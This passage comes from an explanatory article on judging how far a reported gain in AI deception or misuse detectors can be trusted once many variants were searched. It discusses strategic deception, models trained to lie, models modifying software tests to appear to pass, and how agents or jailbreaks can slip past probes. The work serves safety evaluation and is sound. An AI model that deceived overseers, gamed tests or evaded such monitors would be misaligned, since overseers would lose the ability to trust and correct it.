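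The results in the blog version also support testing on several behaviours. When the agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three similar searches on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, also produced large gains on the benchmark used in the search and almost none elsewhere.

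### When clear examples don't exist

A fresh, varied and large test set can still lack the behaviour the team cares about. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples of strategic deception they need. By this they mean a model systematically trying to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. They focus on strategic deception because a model capable of it might also deceive its testers, whereas ordinary tests can measure a problem like sycophancy.

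One difficulty is that a model may give a false answer only because it was trained to. If researchers fine-tune a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is named Alice, the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

Role-play is harder to interpret. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer but also described its posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They also question whether the model is only role-playing in the insider-trading scenario, which many detector studies use, because there it plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona.

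A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think Gemini's answers are better described as honest, even though Gemini contradicts them in other contexts.

Using a model's written reasoning to label lies avoids some of this ambiguity, because the reasoning sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive. But a test set built this way contains only deception that appears in the reasoning, so we can't use it to tell whether a detector would catch deception that doesn't appear there.

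Another option is to test the detector on models trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many existing models trained this way don't verifiably hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. They built 13 models, verified the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and showed that these beliefs carry over to other tasks. Detectors that use activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. The 13 models are therefore a valuable test, although it remains unclear whether their lies are strategic or learned responses.

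A detector can even do well on correctly labelled lies without detecting anything about lying. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, which claimed not to know the answer. The reply was therefore false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three language models acting as judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether one of the judges could answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were probably using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew, which wouldn't help with a lie about a model's private plans.

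Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic deception. They don't claim that these detectors will fail. A fresh test can still show which of two training subsets gives the better detector on the behaviours the team labelled, and it provides reasonable evidence about similar behaviours. A good result doesn't justify a claim about strategic deception, and neither does a bad one, since Smith and colleagues note that a detector could catch strategic deception perfectly and still miss reflexive lies.

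The team can make the result more useful by testing on behaviours that are worth catching whatever the model's intentions. Smith and colleagues give the example of models that modify software tests so that their code appears to pass. The record of the model's actions shows whether it changed the tests, so the team can label the behaviour without deciding what the model believed.

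## What to do when the evaluation set has already been searched

A fresh test isn't always possible. The scenario may be too expensive to build twice, or the people who built it may no longer be available. Suppose the team has its 255 detectors, the 400 responses it scored them on, and no way to get more data. The best detector scored 0.85, and the one trained on all eight behaviours scored 0.80. The team can still work out how much of that gain could be due to chance, provided it kept the scores of the other subsets.

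### Reporting the search

The write-up should give the number of subsets tried, the full distribution of their scores and the baseline's rank among them. It should label the 0.85 as the result of oracle selection, so that nobody reads it as expected performance.

A reader can use the distribution of scores to separate luck from real differences between subsets. Suppose the 255 scores average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.018, and resampling the responses gives each score an error of 0.0099, as assumed earlier. The true qualities then have a standard deviation of √(0.018² − 0.0099²) = 0.015, so about 70% of the variance in scores is real. Taking 70% of the winner's 0.05 lead over the average subset gives a real lead of 0.035 and an inflation of 0.015. This is close to the earlier estimate, but it uses all 255 scores instead of only the highest.

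If the baseline detector, trained on all eight behaviours, ranks about 128th, it is a typical subset, and the winner's gain over it is roughly the winner's lead over the average. If it ranks 250th, it may have been unlucky, or combining some of the eight behaviours may really make the detector worse. Retraining it with several seeds would show whether the training run was unlucky, but wouldn't reveal bad luck in the evaluation responses.

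A team that searched informally often has no count of the subsets it tried. It can use 255, because dropping and restoring behaviours by hand always produces one of the 255 possible subsets. If the team also tried four layers, there are 1,020 candidates.

Publishing each detector's score on each response is even better. With that table of about 100,000 numbers, anyone can run the tests below without training a detector.

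### Testing whether any subset beats the baseline

White's 2000 paper, cited earlier for its definition of data snooping, also provides a test for this situation, the Reality Check. Its null hypothesis is that even the best candidate is no better than a benchmark. White notes that the test applies directly to a model chosen on a hold-out set. For the team, the benchmark is the all-eight detector, and the test works as follows:

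1. Subtract the baseline's AUROC from the AUROC of each of the other 254 subsets. The largest of these gains, here 0.05, is the observed maximum.
2. Draw 200 lies and 200 honest responses with replacement from the evaluation set, and recompute all 254 gains on this one resample.
3. Subtract each subset's original gain from its recomputed gain. The result is its centred advantage.
4. Record the largest centred advantage.
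5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of recorded maxima that are at least as large as the observed maximum.

After the subtraction in step 3, every subset's advantage varies around zero, as if the subset were exactly as good as the baseline. The recorded maxima therefore show how large the best of 254 gains would be from sampling luck alone. Rescoring all the detectors on the same resample also reproduces the correlations between their errors, so the team doesn't have to assume a value such as 0.8.

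With that value and normal errors, a gain of 0.05 would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.0002 if the team had tested only the winning subset. The Reality Check gives about 0.02, which is a hundred times larger, though the gain is still hard to attribute to chance. For a gain of 0.04, the p-value rises from about 0.002 to about 0.13. To reach a p-value of 0.05, the best of the 254 subsets needs a gain of about 0.046, compared with about 0.023 for a single subset named in advance.

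White demonstrated the test on a search much like the team's. He took 29 indicators that traders compute from past prices and fitted a model to each of the 3,654 possible sets of three to predict daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. Over 758 days, the best model predicted the direction of the market correctly 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for a benchmark that used only the average past return. The best model's p-value was 0.0036 when it was tested on its own and 0.204 under the Reality Check.

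White also tracked the p-value as the search went on. It dropped whenever a new best model appeared. Otherwise it rose, but only slowly because the models' forecasts were highly correlated. The test can therefore still detect a real improvement after a large search.

White's proofs cover averages and smooth functions of averages, whereas AUROC is an average over pairs of responses. The same argument should apply, since the errors in an AUROC are also close to normal at this sample size. In simulations White ran with Ryan Sullivan, the test was typically conservative, rejecting the null hypothesis too rarely. One reason is that step 3 treats even a much worse subset as equal to the baseline. A detector with an AUROC of 0.60 has no realistic chance of being the best, but its noisy gains still raise the recorded maxima.

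A small p-value also shows only that at least one subset beats the baseline. It doesn't show by how much.

### Resampling behaviours instead of responses

The test above treats the evaluation scenario as fixed. If a team has several evaluation behaviours and wants to make a claim about behaviours in general, it has to resample whole behaviours in step 2, keeping the responses to each one together. White similarly resampled his daily returns in runs of consecutive days, in case neighbouring days were related.

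This change makes the test much harder to pass. In the earlier example with four evaluation behaviours, a subset's average score had a response-level error of 0.0077 and a total error, including the subset's fit to those four behaviours, of 0.031. The gain needed for a p-value of 0.05 rises in proportion, from about 0.035 to 0.14. If the baseline is an average subset, the winner's expected lead of 0.097 would easily pass the test when the team resamples responses, but not when behaviours count as a sample.

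Four behaviours are too few even to run the second test properly. Drawing four behaviours with replacement gives only 35 different combinations, all made up of behaviours the team already has. The resamples also vary too little, so for one subset chosen in advance, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would wrongly find an improvement roughly 12% of the time.

A simpler calculation shows that no resampling scheme can fix this. Suppose a subset is no better than the baseline in general, and its gain on each behaviour is equally likely to be positive or negative. It will then beat the baseline on all four behaviours one time in 16, or 6.25%, so a test that relies only on this symmetry can't give a p-value below 0.05, even for a single subset. If all 254 subsets were no better than the baseline, we would expect about 16 of them to beat it on every behaviour. A win on all four evaluation behaviours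 after a full search could therefore easily be due to chance.

With the same assumed errors, the team would need about 33 evaluation behaviours for a gain of 0.05 to reach the threshold.

### An interval for the winner

The team also needs a range of plausible values for the winner's true gain. The usual 95% interval, 0.05 ± 0.027 (0.023 to 0.077), is too optimistic because it assumes that the team chose the subset before seeing the scores.

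One remedy is to calculate intervals for all 254 gains that are wide enough to all be correct at once 95% of the time, so that the winner's interval is reliable whichever subset wins. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the allowed 5% error equally among the candidates. Each interval then extends 3.72 standard errors in either direction instead of 1.96, which gives the winner's gain a range of −0.002 to 0.102. The gains are correlated because they all involve the same baseline score, and accounting for this narrows the range to about 0.001 to 0.099.

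These intervals also cover informal searches. Zrnic and Fithian point out that simultaneous intervals remain valid for any candidate, no matter how the data influenced the choice. A generous count of the candidates widens the intervals only slightly, since counting 1,020 raises the multiplier from 3.72 to 4.06.

However, Bonferroni gives hopeless subsets the same share of the error as close rivals. The zoom correction, which Zrnic and Fithian introduced in 2024, concentrates on the subsets that could plausibly have won:

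1. Imagine a possible set of true values for all the candidates, and calculate how far each one trails the best.
2. Check whether the measured scores are compatible with these values. A candidate close to the best may miss its true value by at most a distance r. A candidate far behind may miss by up to half its gap.
3. Make r as small as possible while ensuring that the real true values would pass this check at least 95% of the time.
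4. Include in the winner's interval every value that the winner takes in some set that passes.

If a candidate is far behind the leader, its score is very unlikely to be off by half the gap, so it uses almost none of the 5%. The close rivals share the rest, so r shrinks when there are fewer of them. If every rival is far behind, the interval returns to the usual ± 0.027.

Zrnic and Fithian also give a quick version of the zoom correction, which starts from the Bonferroni interval and removes the weakest candidates one at a time. For the lower end of the interval, it removes a candidate only if its score trails the winner's by more than four times the current half-width. Here that is 4 × 0.052 = 0.21, so it would remove only subsets with an AUROC below 0.64. If 200 of the 254 subsets had scored about 0.55, and all the gains had the same standard error, the half-width would fall from 0.052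 to 0.046, just enough to raise the lower end above zero. If most subsets score near 0.80, as in the distribution above, the zoom correction gives the same interval as Bonferroni.

The method also lists the candidates that could truly be the best, which are those within twice the half-width of the winner. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers, it narrowed the candidates for the highest win rate from nine models to six. For the team, the list would include every subset above about 0.75, which is nearly all of them. The evidence that some subset beats the baseline is fairly good, but we can't tell from the data which subset is best.

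Other methods calculate the distribution of the winner's score given that it won. Their intervals can become extremely wide when several candidates have similar scores. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's hybrid method avoids this by using simultaneous intervals to limit the width. Zrnic and Fithian found that the hybrid method is typically the most powerful choice when the errors are normal with known correlations. The team could estimate those correlations by resampling.

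### Choosing a correction

If the team wants a single corrected number, the best method depends on how much the candidates truly differ. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman and colleagues compared methods on simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each setting 20,000 times. When the treatments were equal or nearly equal, the winner's uncorrected average was clearly too high. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes, the inflation was small and the uncorrected estimate worked best, because corrections add noise.

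Some corrections overshot, including a resampling method that estimates the inflation from samples smaller than the original. The version that overshot most drew only seven participants at a time from an experiment with 100. Averages over seven people are much noisier than averages over all 100, so the method overestimated the inflation and the corrected value was too low. The ordinary bootstrap is also unreliable near ties, because it treats the measured gap between two candidates as real even when luck produced it. The Reality Check avoids this by centring every candidate's advantage at zero.

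For near-ties, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting removed the bias most reliably. The team can apply it to the scores it already has:

1. Split the 400 responses into halves, each with 100 lies and 100 honest responses.
2. Find the best of the 255 subsets on one half, and measure its gain over the baseline on the other.
3. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two gains.

Luck in the responses doesn't inflate either gain, because neither half is used both to choose a subset and to measure that subset's gain. The average of the two gains slightly underestimates the actual winner's gain, since the team chose that winner using all 400 responses. With the values assumed here, the winner's expected measured lead over the average subset is 0.051 and its real lead is 0.035. Cross-fitting would give 0.031 on average.

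This works because the 255 subsets were fixed in advance, so the team can repeat the whole search on half the data. If a researcher looked at all the scores and then invented a new way to combine tokens, splitting the responses afterwards wouldn't undo that choice.

Another of the methods compared shrinks the winner's lead by multiplying it by the share of the variance that is real, as in the calculation from the published distribution. It often had the lowest average squared error in simulations that Berman and colleagues matched to experiments from a commercial testing platform. The method needs enough candidates to estimate the spread, which 255 subsets should provide. But those simulations had at most ten treatments, so they are only a rough guide to a search of this size.

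The correction changes the gain the team should report, but not the subset it should deploy. Choosing the subset with the highest measured score on the full data led to the smallest loss in true performance in every simulation where the choice mattered.

### Protecting the evaluation set before the search

A team that expects to reuse an evaluation set can limit what each query reveals about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. The researcher can see the training data but can query the held-out data only through the algorithm.

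Thresholdout compares each detector's average result on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the difference is below a threshold, the algorithm returns the training result, so the researcher learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result plus random noise and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results.

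The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Each returned result gets noise of scale σ. The threshold gets noise of scale 2σ, redrawn after each answer that uses up budget, and every comparison gets further noise of scale 4σ. The noise prevents the researcher from gradually fitting a detector to the quirks of individual held-out examples.

This protection requires a lot of data. Dwork and colleagues prove that held-out averages stay within τ of their true values, with probability 1 − β for each query, if the number of held-out examples n satisfies

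n ≥ max{2B/(στ), ln(6/β)/τ²}

where B is the budget. Take τ = 0.05, β = 0.05 and σ = 0.01. A budget of one then requires 4,000 examples, and a budget of ten requires 40,000. The team has 400. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a smaller set might work in practice, but the noise is a problem too. At σ = 0.01, the combined noise in the threshold comparison has a standard deviation of 0.063, larger than the gain the team wants to detect.

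Out-of-distribution testing would use up Thresholdout's budget faster. Thresholdout saves budget when training and held-out results agree, but detectors usually do much better on behaviours seen in training, so almost every query would use some. The team could instead split its evaluation set into an open half and a protected half, but the protected half would contain only 200 responses.

The algorithm is most useful for a long, improvised search on a large dataset. Dwork and colleagues note that it is easy to account for the number of tests directly when the list of candidates is fixed before anyone sees the held-out data. The 255 subsets were fixed in this way, so the Reality Check and simultaneous intervals suit the team better.

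### Behaviours missing from the data

All these methods correct for chance in the team's sample, but not for how well the winning subset happens to suit the evaluation scenario. Every resample of the 400 responses comes from that scenario, and so do both halves in cross-fitting. The p-value of 0.02 and the corrected lead of 0.031 would therefore be the same even if the advantage disappeared in other scenarios.

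Resampling behaviours generalises further, but only to behaviours like the ones in the sample. If every evaluation behaviour involves a lie told in a single reply, no resample will contain a deception that an agent carries out over a hundred steps.

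## How to judge a reported gain

Someone who reads about a better detector usually can't rerun the search or collect new data. They can still judge how much of the gain to believe by asking five questions, in this order:

1. How many candidates did the researchers try?
2. Which data chose the winner?
3. Did the baseline get the same search?
4. What are the test units: responses, scenarios, datasets or behaviours?
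5. What does the claim cover?

The first two questions establish whether selection could have inflated the score. The third helps to tell whether the gain came from a better idea or from more tries, and the last two help to judge how far the result is likely to generalize. The answers differ widely across three searches published in 2026. These searches selected features, designs or prompts rather than training behaviours, but choosing the best of many options can inflate a score in the same way.

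### The candidates and the data that ranked them

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, built a detector that classifies web sessions as coming from humans, ordinary bots or AI agents that control a browser. It uses 17 main features of a session, such as how often the mouse moves and how much the length of clicks varies. To find out how few features are enough, they trained a detector on each of the 9,401 subsets of one to five features.

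They report this number openly, which settles the first question. The problem is with the second. They split their sessions into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, then scored every subset on the test part, which has about 462 sessions. They call the results "out-of-sample" because no detector had trained on those sessions, but the same sessions also determined which subset ranked first. The validation part is just as large, so they could have used it to choose the subset and kept the test part for scoring it.

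The scores are macro-F1, the average of F1 over the three classes. F1 combines precision (the share of sessions labelled as a class that belong to it) with recall (the share of that class that the detector finds). If the detector makes mistakes only between humans and bots, each misclassified session lowers the score by about 1/462, or 0.002. The best five-feature subset scored 0.991, which corresponds to four errors. A fifth error would have lowered its score to 0.989, below the 0.99 that Choudhary and colleagues conclude five features are enough to reach. A subset that misclassifies eight sessions on average would make four errors or fewer about 10% of the time, and the search covered 6,188 subsets of five features.

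They also ran backward elimination, starting with all 17 features and repeatedly dropping the one whose removal hurt the test score least. After two removals, macro-F1 had risen from 0.987 to 0.996, which they attribute to less overfitting. The rise amounts to roughly four fewer misclassified sessions, two instead of six, and they found it by making 33 comparisons on the same test data.

Another experiment in the paper makes that explanation doubtful. Choudhary and colleagues trained the detector on all features with ten random seeds, each with a new sample and split, and macro-F1 averaged 0.996 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The elimination therefore only raised the score to the level the full feature set usually reaches. The starting score of 0.987 was probably an unlucky draw, although it's low enough that the two experiments may also have differed in some other way.

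The paper's main result doesn't depend on either search. With all features, detectors of three types identified AI agents without error in all 30 runs, ten for each type. The five-feature result needs repeated runs too. Choudhary and colleagues retrained that subset with three seeds, but they used a different type of model and a smaller training budget. It scored 0.97. The drop from 0.991 could come from the change of model or from selection. Retraining the original type of model on new splits would help separate the two, and publishing every subset's prediction for each session would let readers run the Reality Check.

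A search can also select a bad detector if the metric it uses has a weakness. One single-feature detector labelled every session an agent, so it found every agent and would have ranked first on recall alone. Its macro-F1 was 0.17, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against using it.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, separated selection from testing more. Their probes flag prompts to Google's Gemini models that ask for help with cyberattacks. They ran one search over probe designs with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and generated and scored about 2,500 designs.

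Kramár and colleagues guided AlphaEvolve's search with a score computed on validation data and some long prompts of a kind they otherwise kept for evaluation. They then retrained two of the resulting designs on their final training data and scored them on the test data. They report that the training, validation and test splits share no prompts, so a design that got lucky on particular prompts during the search should gain little from that luck in its final score. It is less clear whether the final test included any of the long prompts used in the search.

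The final design had a weighted test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe. Its largest improvement was on long prompts that contain an attack, where the share of missed attacks fell from 88% to 5%. That change is too large to be luck. But long prompts had guided the search, so the result doesn't show how well the design works on types of prompt that the search never used. The search didn't use jailbreaks, and the results on them were mixed. The share of missed attacks rose from 2% to 11% on a set of known jailbreaks and fell from 43% to 28% on a set of attacks rewritten as stories.

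Kramár and colleagues believe that some of AlphaEvolve's early progress came from noise, because certain random seeds happened to do well on the measure it was optimising. They also note that the final test results improved less than the search had led them to expect. The error seemed to fall by about half during the search, but by only 28% in the final results. These figures use different error weights and training data, so the difference between them doesn't measure the inflation directly.

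### Tries that nobody counted

Many choices come from a search that the paper never reports. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is a rare paper that acknowledges this. Apollo trained probes to detect deception by Llama-3.3-70B and compared them with GPT-4o, which read the transcript and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. The best probes did about as well as GPT-4o, "although we iterated more on the probes than the baseline".

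The remark doesn't include a number, but it shows which side the extra tries favoured. With equal effort on both sides, GPT-4o might have come out ahead. A rough guess at the number of tries is usually enough to estimate the effect, because the expected maximum of even a hundred equally good candidates is only 2.51 standard deviations above their mean.

The data that guided the iteration matters more. If the researchers kept checking results on the evaluation sets, the probes' scores are too high. If they used only other data, the scores are fair and the improvement may be real. The comparison would still favour the probes, because the researchers could have put the same effort into GPT-4o's prompt.

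### A baseline with only one try

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues first described their deception probes in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) and later presented them at ICML in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. All the probes train on the same short factual statements. The model processes each statement once after an honest instruction and once after a dishonest one, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. Only the pair of instructions differs between probes. The concealment probe's dishonest instruction, for example, is to hide how you know things or leave out relevant context. There are 16 of these targeted probes, one for each type of deception in a taxonomy from psychology. The baseline probe uses Apollo Research's more general pair, in which the model pretends to be an honest or a deceptive person.

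The study reports two gains over this baseline, both averaged over ten evaluation datasets. A single probe, chosen on separate selection examples and used for every dataset, improved AUROC by 0.032. The gain was 0.108 when Natarajan and colleagues instead used whichever of the 16 taxonomy probes scored highest on each dataset, still comparing it with a single baseline probe.

The first version highlights that, on every dataset, at least one taxonomy probe beat the baseline. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If all 17 probes were interchangeable, the baseline would come first on a given dataset only one time in 17, so at least one of the other 16 would beat it 94% of the time. If the datasets were also independent, this would happen on all ten about 55% of the time.

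Natarajan and colleagues already have the probes for a fairer comparison. They wrote 34 more pairs of instructions that vary the wording of a general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, without targeting any type of deception. They could pick the best of these 34 for each dataset and compare it with the best of the 16 taxonomy probes. Picking from 34 benefits slightly more from luck than picking from 16, so if the taxonomy probes still scored higher, the advantage would be hard to attribute to the number of tries.

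Giving each method the same number of tries can change a comparison a great deal. Kramár and colleagues trained every probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. They also report the test loss of the seed with the median validation loss and of the oracle seed, which did best on the test data.

| Design | Test loss, median seed | Test loss, seed chosen on validation data | Test loss, oracle seed |
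|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Linear probe | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |

When the seed for each design is chosen on validation data, AlphaEvolve's design beats the attention probe by 0.010. When both designs use the oracle seed, the lead shrinks to 0.001. A researcher who used the oracle seed only for the attention probe would report that the probe was better by 0.007.

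### How much of the larger gain is real

The two gains in the deception study differ by 0.076, and not all of this difference should be counted as inflation. Deception takes different forms, and a probe that detects lies told under pressure may not detect sandbagging. Even with unlimited responses, choosing a probe separately for each dataset would give a higher average than using one probe for all ten, unless the same probe happened to be best on every dataset. The smaller gain may also understate what one probe can do, because Natarajan and colleagues chose that probe using only 150 examples.

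A gain of 0.108 is too large to explain by luck alone. Several of the ten datasets have about 200 responses, which gives a single AUROC a standard error of around 0.034. If the 16 probes were really no better than the baseline, the best of them would still beat it by 0.061 on average if their errors were independent, or by 0.027 if their errors had the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier.

The gains also vary widely across datasets. On a set of MASK questions about well-known facts, the best taxonomy probe scored 0.697 and the baseline 0.374. The baseline's score is below chance, and reversing it would have given 0.626. The gain of 0.323 on this set accounts for almost a third of the ten-dataset average, and the average gain on the other nine is 0.084. At the other extreme, the gain was 0.001 on Convincing Game, where the baseline already scored 0.984.

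In the split-half test described earlier, the rankings of the 16 probes on the two halves of a dataset had an average correlation of 0.69, which we can use to make a rough estimate of the inflation. Half a dataset has twice the error variance of the whole, so if the correlation between halves is r, then 2r/(1 + r) of the variance between the probes on the full dataset is real. For r = 0.69 this is 82%, which suggests that a bit less than a fifth of the winner's lead over the average taxonomy probe is inflation.

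The inflated share of the winner's lead is much larger on some datasets. In MASK's "doubling down" set, where a model is asked to stand by its lies, the correlation between halves was only 0.20, so about two thirds of the lead would be inflation. This dataset has the second-largest gain of the ten, 0.162. Part of that gain may still be real, since the taxonomy probes could all beat the baseline without differing much from one another.

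The split-half results include ranks but not AUROCs. Cross-fitting with AUROCs would separate the two causes directly. For each dataset, the researchers would pick the best taxonomy probe on half A, then score that probe, the single probe used for all datasets, and the baseline on half B. They would keep responses to the same scenario in the same half and average over many random splits.

The chosen probe's score on A minus its score on B estimates the inflation. The chosen probe's lead over the single probe on B estimates the real benefit of choosing a probe for that dataset. Suppose the chosen probe averages 0.80 on A and 0.77 on B, and the single probe averages 0.71 on B. Then the estimated inflation is 0.03 and the estimated real benefit is 0.06. The inflation on the full datasets would be somewhat lower than 0.03, because scores on half a dataset are noisier.

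This split can't show whether a probe suits a dataset because of the type of deception or because of the wording that all the dataset's prompts share. To find out, the researchers could choose the probe on one dataset and score it on another with the same type of deception.

### What counts as one test

The probe's average gain is measured on ten evaluation datasets, but these cover fewer than ten independent kinds of deception. Five of the ten come from MASK, and two of those have identical numbers of honest and deceptive responses and cover lies about the same sort of facts.

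The examples used to choose the single probe came from three of the ten datasets (AI Liar, Convincing Game and Instructed Deception), so the other seven give better evidence about unfamiliar deception. The paper also lists only 54 responses for AI Liar. If that is the whole dataset, setting aside 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses for selection left two of each for the test, and an AUROC computed from those four can only change in steps of 0.25, unless scores tie.

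Repeating an experiment with new seeds can make the dataset seem larger than it is. Choudhary and colleagues report a 95% interval of 99.984% to 100% for the share of agents their detector finds, based on 22,990 predictions with no errors. Those predictions come from ten detectors tested on the same 2,299 sessions. Counting each session once would lower the bottom of the interval to about 99.84%. Even that is too high for a claim about other agents, because all the unmodified sessions came from one model, Claude, working through one automation tool on ten tasks.

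Kramár and colleagues resampled the 100 seeds to test whether their best designs beat the older ones. One design beat the attention probe in more than 99.6% of resamples, which is strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky training run. But the test data stayed the same throughout, so the resampling doesn't measure how the result would change with different test prompts or new kinds of attack.

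Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on 3,000 samples and evaluated them on about 5,000 others with different trivia questions and different instructions to lie. So a detector couldn't score well just by fitting the instructions in the tuning set, although both sets still consist of trivia questions with an instruction attached.

### What the claim covers

Once the numbers are clear, the last step is to compare them with the text that describes them. In the first version of the deception study, Natarajan and colleagues wrote that "we achieve a mean improvement of 0.108 AUC". They explained in the methods section that they had run all the probes on each dataset and reported the best, but they didn't mention this when they stated the result.

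The ICML abstract is much better because it puts the gain of 0.032 first and describes the 0.108 as the potential found by a "post-hoc oracle analysis", much as Yoo and Skapars call their greedy search an upper bound. But the conclusion still presents 0.108 as an improvement achieved, and the ICML summary for general readers claims a 20% average improvement in detection accuracy without mentioning the oracle. The 20% is a relative gain in AUROC, not accuracy, and users could expect it only if they could identify the best probe for their data in advance.

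Natarajan and colleagues added a test of whether this is possible, using the synthetic datasets described earlier, and the matching probe usually beat the baseline. In the ICML abstract, they write that the results "suggest" the ceiling is achievable when the type of deception is known, but elsewhere in the paper they use the stronger word "confirm".

Even "suggest" overstates the evidence, because the ceiling uses the best probe for each dataset, and on half of the synthetic datasets the matching probe wasn't in the top three. The matching probes for evasion, hoaxes and forgery scored between 0.989 and 0.999, but Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that many other probes also did well on those datasets, so the high scores may reflect a general signal of deceptive intent rather than a good match. The test is also easier than real use, because the researchers told the model which type of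 deception to commit and so knew which probe to apply.

A more direct test would use the ten original datasets. People who hadn't seen any scores would read each dataset's description and name the type of deception, and the researchers would report the average gain of the matching probes. An average close to 0.108 would justify the claim about the ceiling. On present evidence, a team that wants one probe for everything can expect a gain of about 0.03 on data like these ten datasets. The team may gain more if it knows which type of deception it faces, but the study doesn't establish how much more.

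Choudhary and colleagues state the limits of their claim about the browser detector. The bots in their data are synthetic, so the finding that five features separate all three classes depends on how they simulated the bots. They detected agents in real sessions, but they attribute this to the way automation software generates mouse and scroll events, not to how an AI agent reasons. An agent that controlled the mouse through the operating system would probably escape detection.

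A reported number can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to selection. Apollo Research's paper reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%. None of the five questions would have revealed the discrepancy, which was found because Apollo Research had released its code and another team ran it.
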